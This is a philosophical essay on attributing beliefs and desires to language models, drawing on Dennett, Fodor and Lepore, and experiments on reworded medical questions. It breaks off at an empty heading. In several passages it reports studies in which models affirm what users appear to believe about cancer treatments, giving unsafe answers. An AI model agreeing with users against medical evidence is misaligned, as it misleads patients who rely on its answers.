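# Attributing beliefs and desires to language models: can it be done consistently and stably?

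## What it means to attribute a belief to a language model

To attribute a belief to something is to say that it takes some claim to be true. People routinely attribute beliefs to one another and, more loosely, to dogs and chess programs. They now do the same with large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn from large amounts of text to produce text of their own. Philosophers dispute whether such attributions can be literally true. Anyone who relies on a model also faces the more practical question of whether it will keep answering and choosing as something with the attributed belief would.

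Suppose a patient with multiple sclerosis asks a model whether amantadine, a drug doctors use to treat fatigue, is safe for that purpose, and the model says it is safe. In a new conversation, the patient asks whether amantadine is dangerous for that purpose, and the model says it is dangerous, although no new information about the drug has come out in between. What, if anything, did the model believe about the drug's safety?

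Suppose a language model says in answer to one question that a drug is safe, and in answer to another that it is dangerous. The model may have believed throughout that the drug was safe and made an error in the second answer, or believed that it was dangerous and made an error in the first. It may have changed its belief between the two questions. It may have held a single, more hesitant opinion that both answers overstated. The answers may also be compatible, since a drug can be safe for most patients and dangerous for some. Or the model may have had no belief on the matter, and the words "safe" and "dangerous" in the questions largely determined its answers.

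The exchange is invented, but its two questions follow templates from an experiment. In *This Treatment Works, Right?* (2026), Yun, Kapoor and colleagues asked eight models oppositely worded questions about 368 pairings of a treatment with a condition, supplying the same clinical trial abstracts with both wordings. Another model recorded whether each answer took the evidence to show that the treatment made some medical outcome higher, lower or no different, or left the effect uncertain. The two answers agreed in 72.0% of pairs. But when the researchers asked the same positively worded question twice, the answers agreed only 76.2% of the time, so most of the disagreement appeared without any rewording. Rewording added about four percentage points, and some of that may only reflect noisier answers to negative questions, which the researchers didn't repeat. The grading was also rough, because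 the grading model got only about two thirds of the items right on a related, harder benchmark, and "uncertain" against "higher" counted as a disagreement. A single reversal like the patient's is therefore weak evidence about what a model believes, or whether it believes anything.

### Propositional attitudes

Philosophers class believing and wanting as propositional attitudes, which are states directed at something that can be true or false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the standard form of an attribution as "S A that P", where S picks out the subject, A the attitude, and P is a sentence expressing the content, which is what the attitude is directed at. A patient may hope that amantadine is safe while her doctor believes it and a regulator doubts it; these are three attitudes with the same content. Different strings of words can also express the same content,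 as "snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" do. This matters for language models because nearly all the evidence about their beliefs consists of strings of words.

A belief should match the world, whereas a desire is satisfied when the world matches it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* describes this as a difference in direction of fit. If amantadine turns out to be harmful, a doctor who believed it was safe has made a mistake, but a patient who only wanted it to be safe has not.

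Explaining an action takes both a belief and a desire. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor (1935—2017)*, John goes to the store because he wants milk and believes that the store sells it. Neither state alone explains the trip. So no belief leads to a particular behaviour on its own. Someone who believes that it will rain takes an umbrella only if they also want to stay dry and think that umbrellas help.

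The same goes for the model's answer to the patient. "Yes, it is safe" fits a belief that the drug is safe and an aim of informing the patient. It fits equally well with a belief that the drug is unsafe, or no belief either way, and an aim of agreeing with whoever is asking. The second pairing is plausible. In *Validation Bias in Large Language Model Responses to Cancer Treatment Queries*, Kouzy, Vinjamuri and colleagues (2026) ran 1,272 conversations about cancer treatments with 14 models, changing only key words such as "safe" and "dangerous". They rated 14.4% of the conversations unsafe when the user's wording went against the medical evidence, and 5.1% when it went with the evidence. They attribute the difference to a tendency to affirm what the user seems to believe. But 105 of the 111 conversations with the most serious failures involved promotional copy that the user had asked for,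 and writing an advertisement on request is little evidence of believing it. The experiment therefore shows that wording changes what models do, but how much it shows about their beliefs depends on which desires one attributes to them.

There are two main views of what would make an attribution true. According to interpretationism, a system has the beliefs and desires that predict its behaviour well enough when we attribute them to it and assume it is rational. The best-known interpretationists are Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, whose "intentional stance" means predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Smolin and Wilder (2026) use an interpretationist definition for their experiments in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*.

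Jerry Fodor defended intentional realism, the view that beliefs and desires are real internal states with contents, whether or not anyone interprets them. These states cause behaviour, and because they have contents, beliefs can be true or false and desires can be satisfied or not. In *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, Fodor and Lepore describe the conventional picture as a relation between a creature, its mental state and a proposition that doesn't involve an interpreter.

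Given the two answers about amantadine, an interpretationist would collect many more answers and look for the attribution that best predicts them all. A realist could collect the same answers but would treat them as evidence about the internal state that produced them. The two views can disagree when incompatible attributions predict the answers equally well. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dennett and Davidson both accept that in some such cases no fact settles which attribution is correct. For a realist, there can be a fact that settles it even if nobody has found it.

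### How a language model produces an answer

A language model is a neural network, a large set of simple calculating units joined by connections with numerical weights. Training adjusts the weights, which then stay fixed in ordinary use. The weights were therefore the same in the patient's two conversations, but the text in the context window was different. The context window is the text that the model can take into account at one time, including the question, any earlier turns, and any documents or instructions. The models that Yun and colleagues tested had windows of between 128,000 and one million tokens, where a token is a word or part of one. In the second conversation, the model has no access to its earlier answer unless a person or a memory feature copies the first conversation into the second.

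The model writes one token at a time. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token,

P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁),

and the software usually draws one at random in line with those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step. This is why the same question can get different answers. Often the variation is only in phrasing, but *A pragmatic workflow for integrating large language models into toxicological risk assessment* points out that a single token can turn the meaning of a sentence, and every later token then depends on it. If "Amantadine is" continues with "generally" in most runs and with "not" in a few, the few will read like the work of a model with another opinion.

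Users can change the proportion of "safe" answers over many runs by adjusting the temperature, a setting that makes the model's sampling more or less random without changing its weights. This is an objection to treating the proportion as the model's credence, its degree of belief on a scale from 0 to 1. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, report this objection from Keeling and Street, who doubt that any current method of measuring a model's confidence is reliable.

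A network that has been trained only to predict the next token is called a "base model". It continues whatever text it receives, and might well continue a drug company's leaflet in a reassuring tone and an angry forum thread in an alarmed one. Developers turn it into an assistant, such as the one the patient was talking to, through further training on sample conversations and on responses that people have ranked. This "post-training" makes the evidence for beliefs harder to interpret, because it rewards the model for being helpful, and an answer that pleases the user can look like one that reports a belief.

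Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning enters the context window and so affects the answer, but it is not a reliable record of how the model reached it. Millière and Buckner cite evidence that the validity of the written steps can be surprisingly unrelated to whether the final answer is right. Smolin and Wilder found that the beliefs they inferred from a model's behaviour changed meaningfully as it deliberated. They let the model reason for a while, then questioned several separate continuations of the same reasoning. An attribution of belief may therefore need to specify whether it applies before or after the reasoning.

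### Consistency, stability and individuation

An attribution can go wrong in ways that are easy to run together, and the patient's two answers could illustrate any of them.

Consistency is agreement among the answers and choices that one attributed belief should govern, in the same circumstances. Suppose a model puts the probability of an event at 60%. Told to maximise its expected winnings, it then turns down a bet that pays two units if the event happens and loses one unit if it does not. The bet has a positive expected value at any probability above one third, and at 60% it is worth 0.8 units, so the model should accept. If the model gives the same estimate and refuses the bet in every conversation, and the event is defined well enough that both questions are clearly about it, then only consistency has failed. Smolin and Wilder discuss this kind of mismatch and found such effects much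 less common in the most capable models. They also observe that people contradict themselves in the same ways. A contradiction alone can hardly prove that a model has no beliefs unless it also proves that people have none.

An attributed belief is stable if it persists when the context changes without supplying a reason to revise it. Suppose we ask a model whether amantadine seriously harms more than one patient in a hundred. It answers no, recommends the drug and rates the risk as low. After a long exchange about pasta recipes, it answers yes to the same question, advises against the drug and rates the risk as high. Each set of answers is internally consistent, and the proposition is the same both times, so consistency and individuation hold. Stability fails because the belief changed even though the recipes provided no evidence about the drug.

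Individuation is the rule for counting two attributions as the same belief or as different ones. Suppose a model affirms, in every wording and context anyone tries, that amantadine is safe and that its benefits outweigh its risks. If one observer reports the first belief and another reports the second, the model's answers do not settle whether they have reported one belief or two, even though those answers are consistent and stable. The distinction matters when the two questions have different answers, as they do for a drug that has terrible side effects but keeps dying patients alive. A model that calls this drug unsafe but worth its risks has contradicted itself if the two attributions count as one belief, but not if they count as two.

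The original case has the same problem. One review in the collection that Yun and colleagues used found side effects in 10% to 57% of participants taking amantadine, depending on the trial. Both "safe" and "dangerous" can fairly describe a drug with figures like these, so whether the model reversed itself depends on what each word commits it to. Even Fodor, a realist about beliefs, thought the conditions for individuating them "so vague and pragmatic" that they might not suit a scientific psychology, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

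Consistency and stability also need a dividing line, because the question is part of the text in the context window. The natural line is between the question and the text around it. Rewording the question tests consistency, and changing the surrounding text tests stability. Both medical experiments also varied the surrounding text, by asking questions either separately or as successive turns of one conversation. In the study by Yun and colleagues, the gap between reworded and repeated questions grew from 3.0 points to 7.7 when the questions formed a conversation. Kouzy and colleagues found fewer unsafe results in conversation (5.2%) than when questions were asked separately (14.7%). These findings are compatible, since Yun and colleagues measured whether answers agreed and Kouzy and colleagues measured whether they were safe. But neither difference measures instability alone, because earlier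 turns contained remarks, such as a friend's good experience with the treatment, that are a reason to revise a belief, though a poor one.

### The decisions an attributor has to make

Someone who wants to say what the patient's model believed has several decisions to make, and their order matters.

To attribute beliefs to a system, we must first decide how much rationality to assume. If the system might do anything whatever it believed, none of its answers could count for or against attributing a given belief to it. But if we require perfect rationality, any lapse in its reasoning would refute every attribution. Many intermediate requirements are possible. Fodor and Lepore, for example, distinguish requiring a creature's beliefs to be mostly coherent from the much stronger requirement that it believe everything its beliefs entail.

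The attributor then has to specify the content of the belief. For a belief about whether amantadine is safe, this means specifying for whom and at what level of risk. Next, the attributor has to specify the bearer, the entity said to have the belief. The bearer could be the model, the instance of it running in one conversation, or a persona, which is a character the model adopts in that conversation. The patient opened two conversations and so dealt with two instances. If instances are the bearers, their disagreement is no more a contradiction than one between two doctors.

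Anyone attributing a belief to a language model needs to specify what is believed and what holds the belief before choosing tests. Until then, it is unclear which answers the belief should affect and which changes of context should not alter it. Someone who decides the content only after seeing the answers can nearly always find an interpretation on which the model passes.

If tests find that a model consistently and stably treats amantadine as safe, we may be justified in predicting that it will call the drug safe tomorrow and recommend it when asked to choose. This does not show that the drug is safe, since consistent and stable beliefs can be false. A realist about beliefs will still want to know whether any state inside the model represents the drug as safe and causes those answers.

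## How Dennett's intentional stance works and when it succeeds

The intentional stance is one of three strategies Daniel Dennett described for predicting what a system will do, and the only one that attributes beliefs and desires to the system. The other two are the physical stance and the design stance. Dennett (1971) introduced all three in *Intentional Systems*, using the example of someone playing chess against a computer and trying to predict its next move.

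### Three ways to predict a chess computer

From the physical stance, the player predicts the machine's move by applying the laws of nature to its physical state and tracing the effects of each input through the circuits. This would work in principle, but it involves far more variables than anyone could handle. People take the physical stance towards computers mainly when something has gone wrong, as when they predict that a machine will do nothing because it isn't plugged in.

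From the design stance, the player ignores the physical details and assumes the machine will do what its designers built it to do. A player with the program could work out the machine's move by following the instructions by hand. The prediction fails if a component burns out, because the program doesn't cover that.

Even in 1971, the best chess programs were too complex for their own designers to predict from their design. Someone playing against one can still ask what the best move would be for an opponent who wants to win, knows the rules and can see the board, and predict that the computer will make it. This is the intentional stance. It assumes both that the machine works as designed and that the design is good. Dennett called such predictions "precarious". The player may be wrong about the machine's goals or information, or too weak at chess to find the best move. Several moves may be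 equally good, and the program may have a flaw that makes it play a bad one. But the strategy still rules out a great deal, because a typical position allows very many legal moves, of which perhaps half a dozen are worth considering, as Dennett (1981) noted in *True Believers*.

The intentional stance is worth trying when there is reason to think that a system is well designed for some purpose and the physical and design stances are impractical. If the system turns out to be less than rational, the predictor makes allowances. Dennett observed that a predictor who has to make many allowances ends up back at the design stance. For example, someone who expects an older language model to miscount the letters in a word because it processes text in tokens is already using the design stance.

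### From beliefs and desires to a prediction

Dennett gave his fullest instructions for using the intentional stance in "True Believers", which became chapter 2 of his book *The Intentional Stance* (1987). According to *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, a summary of the chapter for AI safety readers, he considered it the flagship expression of his position. The predictor first decides to treat the system as a rational agent, then works out what beliefs it rationally ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose. The predictor works out what desires it ought to have on the same grounds, then expects it to do whatever would further those desires if those beliefs were true.

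Dennett's working rule for beliefs is to attribute all the truths that bear on the system's interests and that its experience has made available. We normally assume that someone who watched a gun being loaded knows it was loaded, but not that she knows the ratio of spectacles to trousers in the room, which she could have counted but had no reason to care about. False beliefs need a special explanation, which consists mostly of true beliefs. For example, a man may wrongly believe that the shop is open because he rightly believes that his neighbour said so and has no reason to lie.

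To attribute desires, the predictor starts with those that nearly everyone has, such as survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain, then adds desires for whatever the system believes is good for it or is the best means to something else it wants. Dennett started from an ideal of rationality, in which a system believes everything that follows from its beliefs and never contradicts itself, and lowered the standard as the case required. Fodor and Lepore dispute that attributing beliefs and desires requires any such ideal.

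One of Dennett's examples shows how much we can predict with the intentional stance. We overhear Mrs Gardner on the telephone, saying that the caller will be home within the hour, is bringing the boss to dinner and should pick up some wine. We can predict that a car will soon stop outside and two people will get out, one carrying a bottle. Dennett imagined Martians who could make the same prediction using only physics, but they would have to calculate the whole journey, including each time the car braked at a junction to avoid a collision.

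Dennett's claims about what such success establishes became stronger over time. In 1971 he left open whether the chess computer really has beliefs, because calling its beliefs "stored information" would not change the predictions. By 1981 he held that any system is a believer in the fullest sense if the strategy reliably predicts much of its behaviour. On this view, to believe a particular proposition is to be a system whose behaviour is best predicted by an interpretation that includes that belief.

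The intentional stance does not justify attributing beliefs and desires to everything, though critics charge that it attributes minds too freely. Dennett considered a lectern that supposedly believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. This attribution correctly predicts that the lectern will not move, but we already knew that and chose the belief and desire to fit, so the attribution adds no predictive power.

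### Real patterns

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) gave an account of what makes any pattern real, in answer to the worry that beliefs exist only in the observer's mind if they are visible only to someone who takes a certain stance. He printed six grids of 900 dots, each made by repeating ten black dots and ten white ones and then adding random errors. Listing every dot takes 900 bits, one for each dot's colour. A grid with few errors can be described much more briefly, as alternating runs of ten black and ten white dots plus a list of exceptions. That list grows with the number of errors, and for the noisiest grid the description is no shorter than listing every dot. On this account, a pattern is real if some description of the data that uses it is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone has found that description.

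The same test applies to beliefs. Suppose that researchers ask a language model 1,000 yes-or-no questions about whether amantadine would be safe for a particular patient at a particular dose, and that about half the answers are yes. Listing the answers costs 1,000 bits. Someone then proposes that the model believes the drug to be safe for patients under 75 and for nobody else. Stating this in some agreed code takes 50 bits, and it gets 950 of the answers right. Anyone who already has the questions can now reconstruct all the answers from the attribution and a record of its 50 errors. If a fraction e of n answers are errors, an efficient code can record which ones they are in about

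n × [−e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)]

bits. With n = 1,000 and e = 0.05, this comes to 286 bits. The whole description costs 336 bits, about a third of the length of the list, so the attribution picks out a real pattern.

The test is easy to pass. A 50-bit attribution that was wrong 36% of the time would still pass. So can descriptions that don't mention beliefs. If the model had said yes to 90% of the questions, noting that it nearly always says yes would have cut the description length to under 500 bits. The lectern example suggests a stricter requirement, that an attribution should also do better than simple descriptions that don't mention beliefs.

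The yes-or-no format may also make the pattern look sharper than it is. Language often forces people to state beliefs and desires more exactly than they hold them, as in Dennett's example of a customer who orders baked beans and is asked how many. A model's "yes" about a patient of 74 may likewise hide uncertainty.

### When two attributions do equally well

Now suppose someone else proposes that the model believes amantadine is safe for patients with healthy kidneys, and at low doses for those with mild kidney disease. This attribution takes 80 bits to state but is wrong only 4.4% of the time. Recording its 44 errors takes 260 bits, for a total of 340. Both attributions succeed, and they give the same result for most patients because kidney function tends to decline with age. They differ for a healthy eighty-year-old, since the model believes the drug is unsafe for that patient under the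 first attribution and safe under the second.

The data don't settle which one to choose. The first is four bits shorter, but a cruder code that used ten bits for the position of each error would give totals of 550 and 520, making the second shorter. The second isn't clearly more accurate either. If the two never err on the same question, they disagree on 94 questions, and the second is right on 50 of them and the first on 44. Ninety-four tosses of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly about 60% of the time.

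More questions might break the tie. If the error rates stayed the same over 10,000 answers, the second attribution would be ahead by about 230 bits. Even then, the first would describe a real pattern, since its 2,914 bits are far fewer than 10,000. Dennett made the point with two gamblers who bet on the next item in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern and allows for many errors, while Brown uses a complicated one and allows for few. Both get rich, and Jones may even earn more by placing more bets while Brown calculates. Later work has tried to make the standard more exact. Martínez and a co-author derive theirs from conditional Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces some data when given other information.

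Dennett also made the stronger claim that two interpretations could remain tied no matter how much evidence we gathered. Suppose that Jones and Brown interpret the same woman, Ella, differently. They agree about most of what she will do. When they bet differently, each wins some of the bets, and neither can find a pattern in the losses that would improve their interpretation. Dennett held that Brown's interpretation need not be better even if Brown correctly predicted that Ella would kill herself and Jones predicted that she would not. He thought there may be no deeper fact about which interpretation gives her real beliefs. But he also held that an interpretation is simply wrong if its defenders need ever more far-fetched excuses for its failures.

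The idea comes from W. V. Quine's thesis of the indeterminacy of translation. Quine argued that two translation manuals for a foreign language could both fit everything its speakers are disposed to say and still give different translations, with no further fact to make one of them correct. Donald Davidson accepted the thesis but thought it harmless, comparing the two manuals to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which record the same temperature in different numbers. Dennett rejected the comparison because two interpreters can make different predictions about what someone will do next, while changing the temperature scale never changes the prediction of whether water will freeze.

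He added that two people may agree on everything a machine will do and still disagree about which of its outputs are mistakes. They could disagree in this way about the model that told a patient that amantadine was safe and later that it was dangerous. If an attribution that counts the first answer as the mistake does as well over many conversations as one that counts the second, then on Dennett's view there may be no fact about which answer was the mistake.

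Dennett thinks there is a negligible risk in practice that radically different interpretations of a person will be equally good. He borrowed a comparison with code-breaking from the computer scientist John McCarthy, in which a longer coded message is less likely to have two unrelated solutions that both fit. This should help with language models, which can produce as much text as anyone cares to collect. But what people see and do also constrains which beliefs we can attribute to them. Almost nothing constrains the beliefs we attribute to a thermostat, since the same device could regulate the water level in a tank without any internal change. A model that only reads and writes text falls somewhere in between, so equally good but radically different interpretations are probably a greater risk for it than for a person.

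### What a language model ought to believe

The intentional stance is worth trying on language models because they are hard to predict from the design stance. Programmers can predict most software that way because they wrote its instructions, but nobody wrote instructions for answering questions about amantadine. Training adjusted the model's weights until its answers were good enough. However, the second step of Dennett's procedure, working out what the system ought to believe, is harder for a language model than for an animal. For animals, Dennett relied on natural selection, which favours creatures that register what matters to their survival. Developers select a language model first for predicting text and then for responses that people rate highly, and whoever deploys it may also give it a character to play. "What it ought to believe" could therefore mean what the evidence supports,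 what is written in its training text, or what its assigned character would think.

The evidence in a model's context window, its training text and the character it plays can support very different beliefs. Suppose the context window contains abstracts of new trials in which amantadine relieved fatigue no better than a placebo but caused no serious harm. Most of the model's training text is older and describes the drug as safe and effective. The developer has also told the model to play a herbalist who distrusts all prescription drugs. We ask whether amantadine works better than a placebo and whether it is safe for most patients. If the model believes what the evidence supports, it should answer no to the first question and yes to the second. It should answer yes to both if it believes what most of its training text supports, and no to both if it believes what the herbalist would think.

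The three readings also predict different answers when the context changes. Without the abstracts, the model on the first reading has only the older recommendations to go on and should now say that the drug works, while on the other two readings it should answer as before. Removing the herbalist should change the answers only on the third reading. An attributor has to choose a reading before seeing the answers. Otherwise, every pair of answers would fit at least one reading, except the pair saying that the drug works but is unsafe.

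The evidential reading is closest to Dennett's own, since he held that a belief should be well founded in evidence. Murray Shanahan stated the second reading clearly in *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022). He argued that when we ask a model who first walked on the Moon, we are really asking which words are most likely to follow that question in human text. Post-training changes the question slightly, to which likely words the raters would also approve of. A model that would have praised or insulted a controversial politician with equal probability might then call him "a well-known politician". On this reading, we are predicting what people write, and it is doubtful that we are attributing a belief to the model at all.

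*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) supports the third reading. It adopts Dennett's criterion for what a model believes, but warns that models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role, and that their beliefs change easily with context. For reasons like these, it concludes that attributing beliefs to models can be significantly harder than attributing them to people or animals.

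Unlike the two attributions about age and kidneys, these readings disagree about simple questions, so a few well-chosen questions would often distinguish them. A model that follows the evidence in one conversation and its character in the next is a harder case. An attribution can cover this by stating when each reading applies, but it then takes more bits to state, and the extra bits are justified only if they improve its accuracy enough.

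### The debate over language models

Shanahan's main concern was the word "belief". It is harmless, he wrote, to say that a watch doesn't realise the clocks have changed, because nobody takes this literally. Language models are so convincing that people may take such shorthand literally. The part of the system that predicts words completes a sentence about Neil Armstrong in the same way as one about Frodo Baggins, although the first answer depends on what happened on the Moon and the second on a novel. He also argued that a system can't have beliefs about the world we share unless it can revise them in response to evidence from that world.

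The first of these arguments would not persuade Dennett. He imagines Martians who could describe a stockbroker entirely in terms of particles, and the stockbroker would still have beliefs. Likewise, a description of how a model selects words does not settle whether we can predict what it will say by attributing beliefs to it. The argument about evidence is stronger, because if a system never responded to evidence, predictions based on what it ought to believe would soon fail.

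Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, explained that his question was when we can use the word "belief" without caveats, and denied having meant that models are merely next-word predictors and so cannot have beliefs. He answered the question by comparing systems with progressively more abilities. The first is the bare model, which does nothing until someone builds it into a larger system. A chatbot comes next, followed by systems that can take in images, then those that can also retrieve web pages or run code, and finally robots. A simple chatbot cannot look to see whether a pot is full of water, and Shanahan regards this kind of checking as the original context for talk about belief. Many current assistants search the web and run code, so by his standard the caution applies less to them than to the chatbots of 2022.

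In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) used interpretationism to argue for attributing beliefs, desires and intentions to models. They began with the opposing idea that a model is a technology for passing on what people have written, like a library or a photocopier. On that view, its words get their meaning only from human authors. They showed that this could be true even of sentences nobody had written before, provided the words and the ways of combining them come from human text.

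Invented names are harder to explain in this way. Lederman and Mahowald asked ChatGPT to choose a historical person, make up a name for that person and give facts about them under that name. It described "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, joined the Committee of Public Safety and died in the reaction against the Terror. They take this to be Robespierre. Presumably no human author had ever called him Marion Starlight, so the name cannot have inherited its reference from the training text. A simple explanation is that the model intends the name to refer to Robespierre. This explanation also predicts how the model would answer further questions about Starlight.

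They count a hypothesis as explaining behaviour well if it is sufficiently simple and makes accurate predictions across a wide range of circumstances, including ones that never arise. Saying that an apple wants to fall is as simple as citing gravity, but it predicts less. This standard is stricter than the bit-counting test, which covers only the answers already collected. They conclude that anyone with some confidence in interpretationism should become more confident that language models have beliefs, desires and intentions.

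It is hard to say how much more confident we should be. Lederman and Mahowald did not check the training data for the name. In their stronger example, a model draws a new picture out of keyboard characters and names its parts. They expected models to manage this task, and their argument assumes success. They also concede that the new names might get their meaning from readers. Even the Robespierre attribution has to allow for an error, because Starlight wrote a famous pamphlet for the rights of the third estate, which sounds more like Emmanuel Sieyès, who outlived the Terror by four decades. Asking the model a series of questions about Starlight's birth, friends and death would show whether "Robespierre" predicts the answers better than "a blend of revolutionaries".

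A language model can explain a drug well and then support it with a trial that never took place. Such lapses matter because when we attribute a belief or desire, we also form many expectations that we don't state. If we say that a doctor believes a drug is safe, we expect her to believe it an hour later and not to cite a made-up trial. The same attribution therefore lets us predict less about a model than about a doctor until we learn which expectations to drop, much as we have learned to expect different things of a dog that "wants to go out" and a person who does.

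Some writers doubt that the intentional stance's success would show much about whether a model has beliefs. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats the stance as a purely practical strategy and warns against taking behaviour that invites it as evidence of real beliefs. This is closer to Dennett's 1971 position than to his 1981 one. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) acknowledges that a model may give inconsistent answers to different users or prompts. But it argues that, if we take Dennett's criterion seriously, the usefulness of treating AI systems as agents is at least good evidence that they are agents.

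According to *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, attributing beliefs to early language models is not necessarily productive, but highly capable models behave coherently enough for such attributions to predict their behavior well.

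## How much rationality an attribution has to assume

Attributing beliefs to something doesn't help us predict anything unless its states lead to one another, and to behaviour, in some orderly way. Dennett took that order to be rationality, and Lederman and Mahowald include the same assumption in their statement of interpretationism. Language models reason badly often enough that whether we can attribute beliefs to them depends heavily on how strictly we interpret "rational".

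Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore thought that nobody had shown the assumption to be necessary. In a chapter adapted from their book *Holism* (1992), Fodor and Lepore examined four principles that an interpreter might have to follow:

- Truth: the interpreter must represent most of a creature's beliefs as true, by the interpreter's own lights.
- Coherence: the interpreter must represent most of those beliefs as coherent, again by the interpreter's own lights.
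- Closure: an interpreter who represents a creature as believing p, where p entails q, must also represent it as believing q.
- Probity: the interpreter must represent the creature as mostly wanting what it would be good for it to have.

Anyone who holds one of these principles thinks it is a necessary truth about attribution, one that no discovery about actual creatures could overturn. According to Fodor and Lepore, Dennett accepts truth, coherence and probity, and accepts closure as an idealisation.

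Closure is by far the most demanding. In *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, Stephen Stich (2011), an early critic of Dennett, illustrates this with a safety engineer called Oscar. The data on Oscar's desk logically entailed an equation that any competent engineer would recognise as a sign of danger, but he did nothing, and the factory exploded. Nobody could have derived the equation at the time, because the derivation needed a theorem that a mathematician proved six months later. Stich points out that this is an impressive defence. If closure held, Oscar would have believed the equation all along and would have no excuse.

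Dennett's interpretationism relies on these principles. No real creature fully satisfies them, so an interpreter has to treat fallible creatures as if they were fully rational, and this is supposed to be what makes attributing beliefs a matter of interpretation. If we can attribute beliefs without assuming full rationality, we lose that reason for interpretationism, and a realist like Fodor can still regard beliefs as plain facts about the believer.

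### Whether prediction needs closure

Dennett argued that we need to assume closure to predict behavior from beliefs. Suppose we attribute to a model the beliefs that amantadine is dangerous for anyone with severe kidney disease and that a certain patient has severe kidney disease. Unless we also assume that the model believes what follows, we can't rule out that it will do "something utterly stupid", in Dennett's words, such as recommending the drug to this patient. If we can never rule that out, he argued, the attribution gives us no predictive power.

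Fodor and Lepore first reply that some predictive power requires only some closure. Attributions would still be useful if creatures that believe p, and believe that if p then q, went on to believe q 87 per cent of the time. The coding test from "Real Patterns" supports this reply. Listing the outcome of each of 1,000 such inferences would take 1,000 bits, while recording which ones failed would take about 557. Any attribution that takes less than about 440 bits to state would therefore still pick out a real pattern.

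An 87 per cent success rate does less for long arguments. If each step succeeds or fails independently of the others, a creature completes five steps in a row with probability

0.87⁵ ≈ 0.50.

We could then predict its immediate inferences fairly well and its remote ones hardly at all. This limits what we can predict from an attribution, but it doesn't restore Dennett's conclusion. We can measure the success rate, and if it is high, the assumption of rationality is true to that extent.

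They also deny that successful prediction always assumes rationality. Some chess players always fall for knight forks, in which a knight attacks two pieces at once and only one can escape. An opponent can set the trap with confidence without knowing what is wrong with the player's planning. Similarly, everyone can predict that a friend will see the Moon as larger near the horizon, though psychologists disagree about whether unconscious inference is involved in the illusion. And people expect tomorrow's newspaper because the newsboy reliably intends to deliver it and people reliably do what they intend. Few have asked what he wants or whether delivering papers is a sensible way to get it. If they ever wonder, they infer from his reliability that he probably has good reasons.

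These predictions need a law, or at least a dependable regularity, connecting one state with another or with behaviour. If state A reliably leads to state B, anyone who knows that a creature is in state A can predict state B, even if the step from A to B is foolish. Fodor and Lepore conclude that Dennett's argument begs the question by assuming that there are no such laws.

The knight fork has a close parallel in language models. Kouzy and colleagues described a tendency for models to affirm what the user seems to believe. Someone who knows about this tendency can predict that a model will be more likely to endorse a useless treatment if the user sounds convinced that it works. The prediction refers to what the user believes and what the model will assert, and it works whether or not agreeing is rational.

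Dennett's answer, which Stich quotes, is that we do predict lapses in everyday terms ("He'll forget all about your knight"), but only from loose generalisations about human frailty. If anyone gave these generalisations rigorous support, he says, the predictions would become predictions from the design or physical stance. That seems wrong about the model that agrees too readily. A researcher could measure the tendency to the nearest percentage point without knowing how training produced it, so predictions based on that measurement wouldn't rely on knowledge of the design.

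A better defence of Dennett is that such predictions succeed only against a background of rational behaviour. When we say that a player missed a fork, we assume that the player knows how knights move and would rather keep both pieces. Fodor and Lepore reply that this claim needs an argument, and they suspect that regularities might explain the ordinary cases too. The chess example does seem to need the background. But a player who knows the moves and dislikes losing pieces need only be moderately rational, which is much less than Dennett's argument for closure requires.

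### Evolution and "shmeliefs"

Dennett supported the truth principle by appealing to natural selection. He imagined explorers on a distant planet who find things that move about, multiply and decay but otherwise resemble nothing on Earth. If natural selection has been at work there, the explorers can assume that these creatures respond appropriately to common events in their environment, and so can interpret them. He added that a capacity for belief would have no survival value unless it were a capacity to believe truths.

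Stich objects that natural selection favours useful beliefs, which need not be true. An animal that falls ill once after eating a berry may do well to treat every similar berry as poisonous, even if most are harmless. Fodor and Lepore add that a creature can owe its survival to some of its traits and not others. For example, the fact that sheep evolved and are stupid doesn't show that evolution selected them for stupidity.

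Their main objection would stand even if the biology were perfect. If evolution explains why beliefs are mostly true, then their truth is a historical fact that could have been otherwise, so the truth principle is not necessary. The principle would also hold whatever any interpreter does, so it doesn't support interpretationism. They add that, on this view, fossil evidence could refute scepticism.

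The alternative is to say that the principle follows from the concept of belief. Dennett sometimes seems to have meant this, since he called a system of mostly false beliefs a conceptual impossibility. Fodor and Lepore reply by inventing "shmeliefs", propositional attitudes that have the same functional roles, qualitative feel (if any) and truth conditions as beliefs. The only difference is that no rule of language requires shmeliefs to be mostly true. If beliefs must be mostly true by definition, then a creature that is mostly wrong has no beliefs, but it may have many shmeliefs, which would guide its actions just as beliefs would. If a creature happened to be mostly right, it would be very hard to tell whether it had beliefs or shmeliefs.

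To rule out shmeliefs, Dennett would have to show that a state can have content only if it belongs to a mostly true and coherent set, and he can't show that by defining the word "belief". He later tried to join the two halves of the argument by saying that claims about biological function are interpretations, made by taking the intentional stance towards "Mother Nature". Fodor and Lepore compare this to telling a story in which Father Erosion wants to wash away the topsoil and the Tree Fairy stops him. Forests either have the function of protecting topsoil or they don't, whether or not anyone tells the story.

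The dilemma carries over to language models, with training in place of evolution. We have to measure whether training has made a model's answers mostly true, and the result will vary by subject and model. Someone could instead stipulate that a system has no beliefs if it makes as many mistakes as a language model does. But the model may then have shmeliefs about amantadine, and a patient who wants to know what the model will say next should be just as interested in those as in beliefs.

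### The relabelling argument

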